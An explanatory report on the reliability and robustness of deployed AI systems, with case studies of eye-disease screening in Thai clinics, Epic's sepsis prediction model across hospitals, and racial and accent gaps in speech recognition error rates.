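# Reliability and robustness of AI systems that people use, across operating conditions

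## What reliability and robustness mean for a system people use

Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Robustness is how well that performance holds when conditions depart from the usual ones. AI researchers took both terms from older branches of engineering, such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators want to know how often a part will fail before anyone depends on it. The terms are harder to apply to AI because much of an AI system's behaviour comes from its training data, so nobody can predict from a specification what it will do with an input unlike that data. Users keep supplying such inputs. For example, they will use a translation app tested on news articles to translate menus, slang and handwriting.

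Consistent performance and confident users do not guarantee that a system is safe to release. People who build or buy these systems often reason, understandably, that consistency builds confidence and that the two together make a release safe. But consistency, in the strict sense, means only that repeated runs of the same task give the same result, so a tool that returns the same wrong answer five times is consistent. Users can also grow confident after a month of only easy cases. It therefore matters exactly what someone means when they call a system reliable.

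### The two terms and the operating envelope

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter definition from software engineering, in which reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. This probability can fall quickly as the period gets longer. If a system is right on 98% of uses and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through fifty uses without a mistake is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

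Writers on AI define reliability and robustness in different ways. The ISO/IEC (2023) quality model for AI systems treats robustness as one component of reliability. NIST uses "robustness" and "generalizability" as synonyms, whereas *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats generalizability as part of reliability and uses "robustness" only for resilience under attack. Buyers should probably ask vendors which of these they mean by "robust".

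The operating envelope separates usual conditions from unusual ones. It consists of the users, inputs, places, tools and surroundings for which someone makes a reliability claim. In automated driving, the envelope is called the operational design domain, and it might consist of one city's mapped streets, day and night, in rain but not in snow. Reliability is how well the system performs inside the envelope, and robustness is how its performance changes as conditions approach the edge or go past it.

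Calling a system robust makes sense only if one also says what it is robust to. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European standards, asks for both "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that a proper claim should specify the model or system, the behaviour that must hold, the conditions under which it must hold, and the minimum acceptable level. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when a tester adds random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test is no evidence about how the classifier handles fog or blur. They also distinguish naturally occurring changes, such as a worn sensor or a new population of users, from deliberate attacks, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

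NIST also says that a robust system should limit harm to people in unexpected settings, even if it can no longer do its job there. This depends on the system's fallback, which is what it does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping or calling a person. A related behaviour is abstention, in which the system declines to answer or hands the case over because it may be wrong. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) assigns performing correctly and failing safely to separate audits with separate methods. This seems right, because a car that drives very well may still stop dangerously when it cannot continue.

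### Failure, envelope and evidence

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it states what counts as a failure, the operating envelope, and the evidence. If any of these is missing, the other two no longer constrain what can be claimed. For example, a vendor with a precise envelope and many test results can still call almost any outcome a success if nobody has defined failure.

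Their worked case uses data from self-driving test cars in California. Failure is a disengagement, the moment at which a car leaves autonomous mode. The envelope is the state's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The evidence is 479 disengagements at four companies and the miles their cars drove. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224 against 58 for Zoox, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high (0.593 against 0.083). Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's decline was too small to distinguish from chance. The figures support a claim about disengagements but only a weak one about safety, because dangerous driving isn't counted if the person at the wheel does not take over.

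Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a system whenever they change a model, prompt, tool or policy, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold. This retesting is expensive for a product that its maker updates every few weeks. For the same reason, a reliability figure is hard to use without a version number.

Pan and colleagues count abstention as reliable behaviour when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. This principle is sound, because the alternative is an invented answer. But a system that abstained on every case would never be wrong, so anyone who counts abstentions as successes also has to report how often the system answers.

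Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the classical approach applies. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the probability formula yet applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes failure harder to define. It may also encounter web pages and requests that nobody listed at design time, so its envelope is not fully specified. In the meantime, they propose measures of an agent's behaviour. Pan and colleagues think the established methods still work if engineers reinterpret terms such as "repair" and "exposure". The disagreement narrows if a developer restricts the agent's job, because an envelope for issuing refunds on one airline's bookings is much easier to write down than one for "help with anything".

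### How the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. If X is the inputs and Y is the correct answers, their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y). Each kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other fixed.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The model should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian, but contrast and brightness differ, and few pedestrians in the training data look the way they do at night.

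In a label shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes, while each type of outcome looks the same as before. For example, suppose a spam filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of genuine mail. At an address where 10% of 10,000 messages are spam, it flags 900 spam messages and 450 genuine ones, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. At an address where only 1% of 10,000 messages are spam, it flags 90 spam messages and 495 genuine ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Neither the filter nor the spam itself has changed, but the owner of the second address will rightly consider the filter broken for their purposes.

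Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, P(Y|X). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of software that sorts articles into local news and world news. An article about a council election is local news in one town and world news in another, so a sorter trained by one newspaper will mislabel stories for a newspaper elsewhere. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because the relation between input and answer is what a model of this type tries to learn. It is also hard to notice because the articles look the same as before, so a monitor that checks only the inputs will not detect it.

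In practice, these kinds occur together. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes Google Flu Trends, a service meant to predict flu outbreaks so that health officials could assign resources. It did well at first. Then search algorithms, users' behaviour and the wider social setting all changed in ways the programmers had not anticipated, and Google withdrew the site after two years.

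### What an average hides

A system can have good average accuracy for a long time while performing poorly in some conditions. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time in ordinary conditions, which make up 95% of uses, and 60% of the time in rare ones, which make up the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. If the rare conditions grow to 30% of uses, average accuracy falls to 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 60% = 86.6%, even though the system itself has not changed.

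| Share of uses in rare conditions | Errors per 1,000 uses, ordinary conditions | Errors per 1,000 uses, rare conditions | Total errors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 (of 950 uses) | 20 (of 50 uses) | 39 | 96.1% |
| 30% | 14 (of 700 uses) | 120 (of 300 uses) | 134 | 86.6% |

Even at the start, the rare conditions produce slightly more than half of all the errors. These conditions are rare across all uses, but a particular person may always be in the weak condition. For that person, the system is right 60% of the time, whatever the published figure.

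NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and suggests breaking results down by segment. These two pieces of advice conflict slightly, because a representative sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about 50 from the rare conditions, which gives the 60% figure a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. A tester who wants to know how bad the weak condition is has to seek out more cases of it. Pan and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call accelerated testing. It concentrates effort on the parts of the envelope where failures are more likely or more severe.

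A rare condition can also make many units or safeguards fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors independently, both miss 0.25% of errors. If they miss the same errors, that figure is 5%, and the second checker catches nothing the first missed. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities for this reason, citing experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

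### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems attach a confidence score to their output, and the score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks one class of cases above the other, such as successes above failures.

Suppose a system gets seven of ten cases right. A confidence score of 70% on every case is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers are right, but it has no discrimination, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. If the system instead gives each right answer a score of 99% and each wrong answer 90%, discrimination is perfect, because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But calibration is poor, because the average confidence is 96.3% when only 70% of the answers are right, and none of the answers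 marked 90% are right.

The flat 70% helps a manager decide whether to use the tool and how many corrections to plan for. It is useless for abstention, since any cut-off accepts all ten cases or none. The overconfident score is excellent for abstention once somebody has checked it against known answers and set the cut-off at, say, 95%, but it is dangerous for a user who has no such cut-off and reads "90%" off a screen. Pan and colleagues want both calibration and discrimination wherever a threshold determines whether a system acts, abstains or asks a person. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent ones, while discrimination had improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

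### The person and the system together

A human-centred assessment of reliability evaluates the person and the system together. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed. A test that compared the model's answers with the documents it retrieved would have found no error.

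A user working with a system can get more cases right than the system would alone, or fewer. Suppose a system is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and, for simplicity, that a user who rejects a wrong output gets the case right, while a user who rejects a right output gets it wrong. A user who accepts 95% of the right outputs and rejects 40% of the wrong ones gets 855 + 40 = 895 cases right, five fewer than by accepting every output. A user who accepts 98% of the right outputs and rejects 80% of the wrong ones gets 882 + 80 = 962 right.

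The second user comes closer to appropriate reliance: using a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is a pattern of behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust, which experiments can raise or lower with a run of successes or a single failure. How reliable a system must be also depends on the person and the system together. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when acting alone.

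Shneiderman's 2020 framework aims to guide designers in combining automation with human control. It treats the two as separate dimensions, each of which can be low or high. Shneiderman is challenging a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, on which more automation always means less human control. Their scale runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. A phone camera is high on both of Shneiderman's dimensions because it sets focus and aperture by itself while the user frames the picture and can tap to refocus. An airbag is highly automated and gives its user no control, which is appropriate because there is no time for any. A piano has little automation and gives its player a lot of control.

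Shneiderman's best example is the pump that gives pain medication to hospital patients. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount and has little automation or control. A more automated pump could choose doses from body sensors, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control, but it must lock between doses, typically for six to ten minutes, to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to set a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient, and connects hundreds of pumps to a control centre where hospital staff watch for failures.

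He also warns against extremes of human control and automation. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and nobody trained the pilots to override it.

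The framework also assigns responsibilities. Reliability comes from technical practices: audit trails like an aircraft's flight recorder, benchmark tests, and continuous review of data as the context of use changes. Safety comes from management, through leaders who commit to it and staff who can report failures and near misses. Trustworthiness comes from independent oversight by regulators, certifiers, auditors and insurers. Shneiderman prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it. He keeps the same division in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022), the web page for his later book. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that trustworthiness has a broader meaning in the European policy tradition, where it includes transparency, privacy and human oversight as well as reliable performance.

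The division helps in asking who should have done what, but most failures do not fit neatly into one category. The superseded repair procedure could be the fault of whoever maintained the document store, designed the screen, or trained the technician, and only some of that work is technical practice. Shneiderman uses examples of working designs to argue that more control and more automation together produce more reliable systems. He has not shown this by measurement, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future research. He also leaves open two problems with keeping a person in charge. People lose the skills they will need when the automation fails, and they find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act.

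## Medical screening and warning tools moved to new clinics and hospitals

Developers usually test a diagnostic tool first on stored, cleaned records. The results may not hold when a clinic uses the tool with its own cameras, staff and patients. Researchers have followed two such moves unusually closely. Google introduced a system for detecting eye disease in Thai clinics, and hundreds of American hospitals turned on a sepsis warning score that came with their records software. Both tools have a narrower job than a chatbot that gives medical advice, so their successes and failures are easier to count.

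### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry set a goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks of patients, and the specialist usually replied within another week or two. Nurses sometimes sent worrying images by instant message and usually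 had an answer in days. Most nurses could recognise a diseased eye but could not grade the severity of the disease.

Google's system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%, which its developers called "human specialist level". *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) had already reported that 4,595 of 29,943 stored images from the national screening programme, about 15%, were not gradable. An accuracy figure for the gradable images therefore leaves out the patients whose images could not be graded.

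Beede's team at Google Health observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, which Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* locates in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. In use, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, to protect accuracy, had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. It was working as they intended, but they had not designed it for the conditions in these clinics, where nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

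A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. The internet connection also caused delays because the system processed images in the cloud. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that uploading each image could take 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

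Some nurses still liked the system. They hoped to improve their own grading by comparing it with the system's, whereas critics of such tools fear that users will lose skill. They also hoped to use its results as proof when senior doctors dismissed their readings. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the tool.

### What a refusal costs

With a stricter image-quality threshold, the system makes fewer errors but rejects more images. Whether that helps patients depends on what happens to them after their image is rejected.

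Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that needs treatment. 800 of the images are clear and 200 are poor, and disease is equally common in both groups. The model misses 5% of the disease in clear images and 30% in poor ones. If it grades every image, it misses 4 + 6 = 10 patients. If the clinic sets the model to reject all 200 poor images, it misses only 4, and its accuracy on the images it grades goes up. But 200 people then have to travel to a specialist, and 180 of them are healthy. If they all go and the specialist finds every case, the total missed is 4. If only half go, 10 of the 20 with disease are never diagnosed, and the total rises to 14, which is 4 more than if the model had graded every image.

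In this example, refusing poor images finds more disease only if fewer than 30% of the refused patients fail to reach the specialist, because the model would have missed 30% of the disease in those images. Engineers can measure the model's miss rate in a laboratory, but the no-show rate depends on local conditions such as bus routes and wages.

A clinic can also change what happens when the system rejects a photograph. The Google team considered training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and adjusting the model to cope better with imperfect pictures. Staff can also dilate the patient's pupils and retake the photograph on the spot. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* summarises a study of another screening system, IDx-DR, in which staff did this for 440 of the 472 patients whose first photographs were ungradable. The system could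 grade 93.5% of patients under 70 and 85.3% of older patients when dilation was available, compared with 61.9% and 31.0% without it. A clinic with many elderly patients should therefore expect more rejections than the published average.

Commenting on the Thai study, Michael Abràmoff, the eye doctor whose company developed IDx-DR, told MIT Technology Review that human doctors disagree all the time. He said an AI system has to fit into a process where people discuss sources of uncertainty instead of just rejecting them.

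### Accuracy in the field, and what followed

The interviews and a trial of the system's accuracy took place over much the same period. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) included 7,651 patients at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system's accuracy was 94.7%, against 93.5% for the regional specialists who read the same images. The system flagged 91.4% of patients with such disease (sensitivity), against 84.8% for the specialists. It correctly did not flag 95.4% of patients without such disease (specificity), against 95.5% for the specialists.

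The system's accuracy largely held up in the clinics, although headlines in 2020 described a laboratory success that fell short in real life. However, fewer patients got an answer, and answers came more slowly, neither of which an accuracy figure measures. A specialist re-read every image as a safeguard, so the trial did not test what would happen if the clinics relied on the system alone. The trial referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that total combines patients with disease, patients with poor vision and patients whose images nobody could grade, so it does not show how many journeys the quality threshold caused. A commentary in the same journal, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, raised slow internet, camera and operator problems, and access to care after a referral as open issues.

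Google went ahead with screening in Thailand, and in February 2025 it announced a plan with the company Perceptra to provide about a million free or subsidised screenings over ten years for underserved people (Google, 2025). That is about 100,000 a year, under 4% of the 2.7 million implied by the ministry's target and the 2020 patient count. By then, other systems had also been tested prospectively. The 2026 review *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* in Retinal Physician describes a 900-patient trial that showed 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity and led to the first American clearance in 2018. It also describes a later evaluation of a rival product, EyeArt, on 30,000 consecutive patients at three British screening centres. The evidence for accuracy is now fairly good, but a health service still has to find out for itself how many of its patients the system will reject and where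 they will go.

### A sepsis score at one hospital

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model recalculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from data in the record. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters. By 2021, the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

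Epic's documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

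At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83%, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In Epic's own results, 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*.

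Epic disputed the study. In a statement to Fierce Healthcare for *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an Epic representative said that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital must do before using the tool. The representative argued that the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, while ward doctors and nurses would do better with a higher threshold and fewer false alarms. Epic also denied being secretive, saying that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy measurements.

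The point about thresholds is correct but limited, because an AUC covers every possible threshold, and raising the threshold cannot recover any of the 67% of septic patients the model missed at the lower one. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes another study that found this pattern in data from 2019 and 2020. At its highest thresholds, the model was more accurate than simpler bedside scores, but it missed more true cases and was less timely.

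Part of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. In Medical Xpress's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to a hospital or its patients. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the two sides had not agreed on what counts as a failure, so their figures measured different things.

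### How a late warning can look early

The score had another problem that is harder to see in an AUC. Researchers could count it as an early warning even when a doctor had suspected sepsis first. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics, those orders go into the patient's record, which the model uses, and the score rises. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis some hours later, a researcher comparing those two times counts the score as a successful early warning.

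Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and doctors already suspect it in 80 of them before the score crosses its threshold. The score flags 70 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 75%, but only five of its alerts identified sepsis that doctors didn't already suspect. Similarly, among the patients with sepsis in Michigan, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

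Researchers at the same university later tested the idea by removing data from after clinicians had acted. HealthITAnalytics reported that the model's predictive accuracy was about 53%, barely better than chance, on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) quotes Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, who suspected that some of the health data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis. The first version of the model did use antibiotics as an input.

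### The arithmetic of alerts

As with the earlier spam filter, a label shift changes the share of alerts that are correct. If Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and r the sepsis rate, that share is

Se × r / (Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)).

In the Michigan data, sensitivity (Se) was 0.33, specificity (Sp) was 0.83, and the share of hospital stays with sepsis (r) was 0.066. The table shows what these figures imply for 10,000 stays, and then for a hospital where sepsis is half as common.

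| Sepsis rate | Septic patients | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 660 | 218 | 1,588 | 12.1% |
| 3.3% | 330 | 109 | 1,644 | 6.2% |

The first row reproduces the study's 12%. In the second row, staff answer almost as many alerts as before but find half as many septic patients, so they answer about 16 alerts for each septic patient they find, up from about 8. After so many false alarms, nurses may understandably respond more slowly to the next alert.

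The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, and real hospitals don't. Results from the model's second version show how misleading the assumption can be.

### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released an updated version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It replaced the original's single regression formula with a large set of decision trees and lets each hospital adjust the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted the model locally. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own figures. On the same patients, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the updated model performed better at every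 site and every threshold.

To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues found the score at which the model caught 60% of septic patients in each.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
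| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, so the formula with Michigan's specificity would predict that only about 6% of its flagged patients had sepsis. The actual figure was 20%, because the model separated patients with and without sepsis much better there. Wong and colleagues think the model works better on infections acquired before admission than on those that develop during a complicated hospital stay, which were more common at the two specialist referral centres. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, with no sign of the problem on the screen.

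The new version also did better at detecting sepsis before clinicians did. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients it caught, the model flagged sepsis a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did, depending on the site. This is probably the strongest evidence in the model's favour. However, the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded patients whose sepsis nobody ever treated, for whom a warning would matter most.

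The headline figures also exclude patients who became septic in their first hour, before their blood count was back, because the model cannot give a reliable score that early without one. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all septic patients. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. The ungradable photographs in Thailand raise the same problem of how to count cases the model cannot assess.

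Results also depend on whether one counts patients or alerts. A patient-level test counts a sepsis case as detected if any score during the stay crosses the threshold, and the median Michigan patient had 93 scores. A nurse, however, needs to know whether a given alert means the patient will soon develop sepsis. On that measure, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who became septic within 12 hours. A June 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reported an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, while the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that discrimination, precision and lead time varied considerably with the definition of sepsis, and that the high false-positive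 rate might limit the tool's use.

None of this establishes whether the alerts save lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

### What a hospital can do about it

A tool's performance figures may not hold at a new hospital, so a careful engineer will start with a silent trial. The hospital runs the model on live patient data, hides the scores from staff, and later compares them with what happened. If doctors saw the alerts, they might order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders count towards the definition of sepsis, the model would appear to have been right. To measure a sensitivity near 60% to within 5 percentage points either way, a hospital needs about 370 septic patients, which means roughly 17,000 encounters at MetroHealth's overall sepsis rate of 2.2%. MetroHealth sees that many in about two months, but a small rural hospital might need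 years and would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

The hospital then sets its own threshold, which depends partly on staffing. At 60% sensitivity, the revised model would flag about 50 patients a day at Michigan, of whom six or seven would have sepsis. A dedicated team could perhaps see all 50, but ward nurses with other work probably couldn't, so Epic was right that different responders need different settings. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduces the number of alerts, as Wong and colleagues calculated in 2026, but it does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

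Recalibration corrects the probabilities attached to the scores. If only the sepsis rate has changed, a hospital can convert each probability to odds, multiply by the ratio of the new site's sepsis odds to the old site's, and convert back. For example, a 20% risk has odds of 0.25. If the sepsis rate falls from 7% to 3.5%, the ratio is about 0.48, the new odds are 0.12, and the corrected risk is about 11%. This correction lowers every patient's estimated risk without changing the order of the patients, so the AUC does not change. It could not have raised the original model's AUC of 0.63 at Michigan. That would require retraining the model on local patients or giving it better inputs.

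After launch, the hospital has to watch for drift, a gradual change in patients, equipment or practice that makes the first measurements out of date. It can track some signals before diagnoses are known, such as the number of alerts a day, the share of patients with no blood count or, for an eye-screening tool, the share of images refused at each clinic that week. A sudden rise in refusals at one clinic may only be due to a dirty lens. The share of correct alerts takes longer to measure and is noisier. Michigan's original model flagged about 670 stays a month, with 12% correct, so the monthly figure would vary by chance between roughly 9.5% and 14.5%. A fall to 6% would stand out in the first month, but a slow slide to 10% could take most of a year to confirm.

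Even good monitoring can misjudge a model's accuracy when staff see the alerts and act on them. Their actions can produce false confirmations, which a silent trial avoids. A correct alert can also look false if it leads to treatment that stops sepsis from developing. Wong and colleagues call this a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. They checked for it by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no significant change.

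Finally, the hospital needs a rule for switching the tool off, and it should write the rule before launch, before staff get used to the alerts. The rule might apply when fewer than 8% of alerts are correct for two months in a row, or when a software update goes live without a new silent trial. It should name the person who can act on it and say what staff will do instead, such as returning to bedside screening by nurses. Singh proposed something similar in 2021, when he called for models that outsiders can check and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless. Switching a tool off is hard in practice. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not run the old and new models silently side by side, because their staff already depended on the alerts for patient care. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

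## Speech recognition across speakers, accents and recording conditions

For speech recognition software, every new speaker is a new operating condition. Accent, age, illness, the microphone and background noise all change the sound of the same words. A hospital can run a silent trial of a sepsis score on its own patients, but the maker of a dictation app can't run a trial for each customer, so it has to test on a sample of speakers. The results depend heavily on who is in the sample.

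### Word error rate

The standard measure is word error rate, or WER. A tester compares the software's transcript with a careful human one and counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken.

Suppose a doctor dictates "The patient must not take aspirin before the operation tomorrow". One system writes "This patient" instead of "The patient", and another leaves out "not". Each has made one error in ten words, so both have a word error rate (WER) of 10%. The first error is harmless, but the second reverses the instruction and could lead to serious bleeding.

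Insertions can push WER above 100%. If nobody speaks, the formula divides by zero, so WER cannot score software that writes words over silence.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The test used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched on the speaker's age and gender and on clip length. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, the transcripts were unusable for 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

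Recognisers at the time generally combined an acoustic model, which relates sounds to words, with a language model, which predicts the next word from the previous ones. The researchers looked for the cause of the gap in both. Vocabulary did not explain it, because the vocabulary of Google's system included at least 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those white speakers used. Three public language models, which stood in for the companies' private ones, predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better. The researchers then compared identical short phrases spoken by both groups, such as "and my mother was a". Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers. Since the words were the same, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models, which had probably been trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

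This is good evidence that sound caused most of the gap, but the language models may also have contributed. For one of the three, "he a pastor" was far harder to predict than "he's a pastor". The Black speakers also used fewer distinct words, which makes text easier to predict and could hide any difficulty the models had with their grammar. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites later work that found more errors around "habitual be", as in "she be working".

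The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region could also have affected the results. However, the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used the fewest dialect features, had a median WER of 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. The researchers also excluded recordings with significant background noise, so errors would probably have been more common in a car or a busy kitchen.

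### How far the gap has closed

Recognition has improved a lot since then, but comparing figures from 2020 and 2026 is misleading if the recordings differ. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested older and newer models on the same recordings. The table shows some of its WERs, in percent. The figures by accent come from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings. Whisper is a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022.

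| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3 | 41.6 | – | – |
| Whisper small | 10.5 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 17.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
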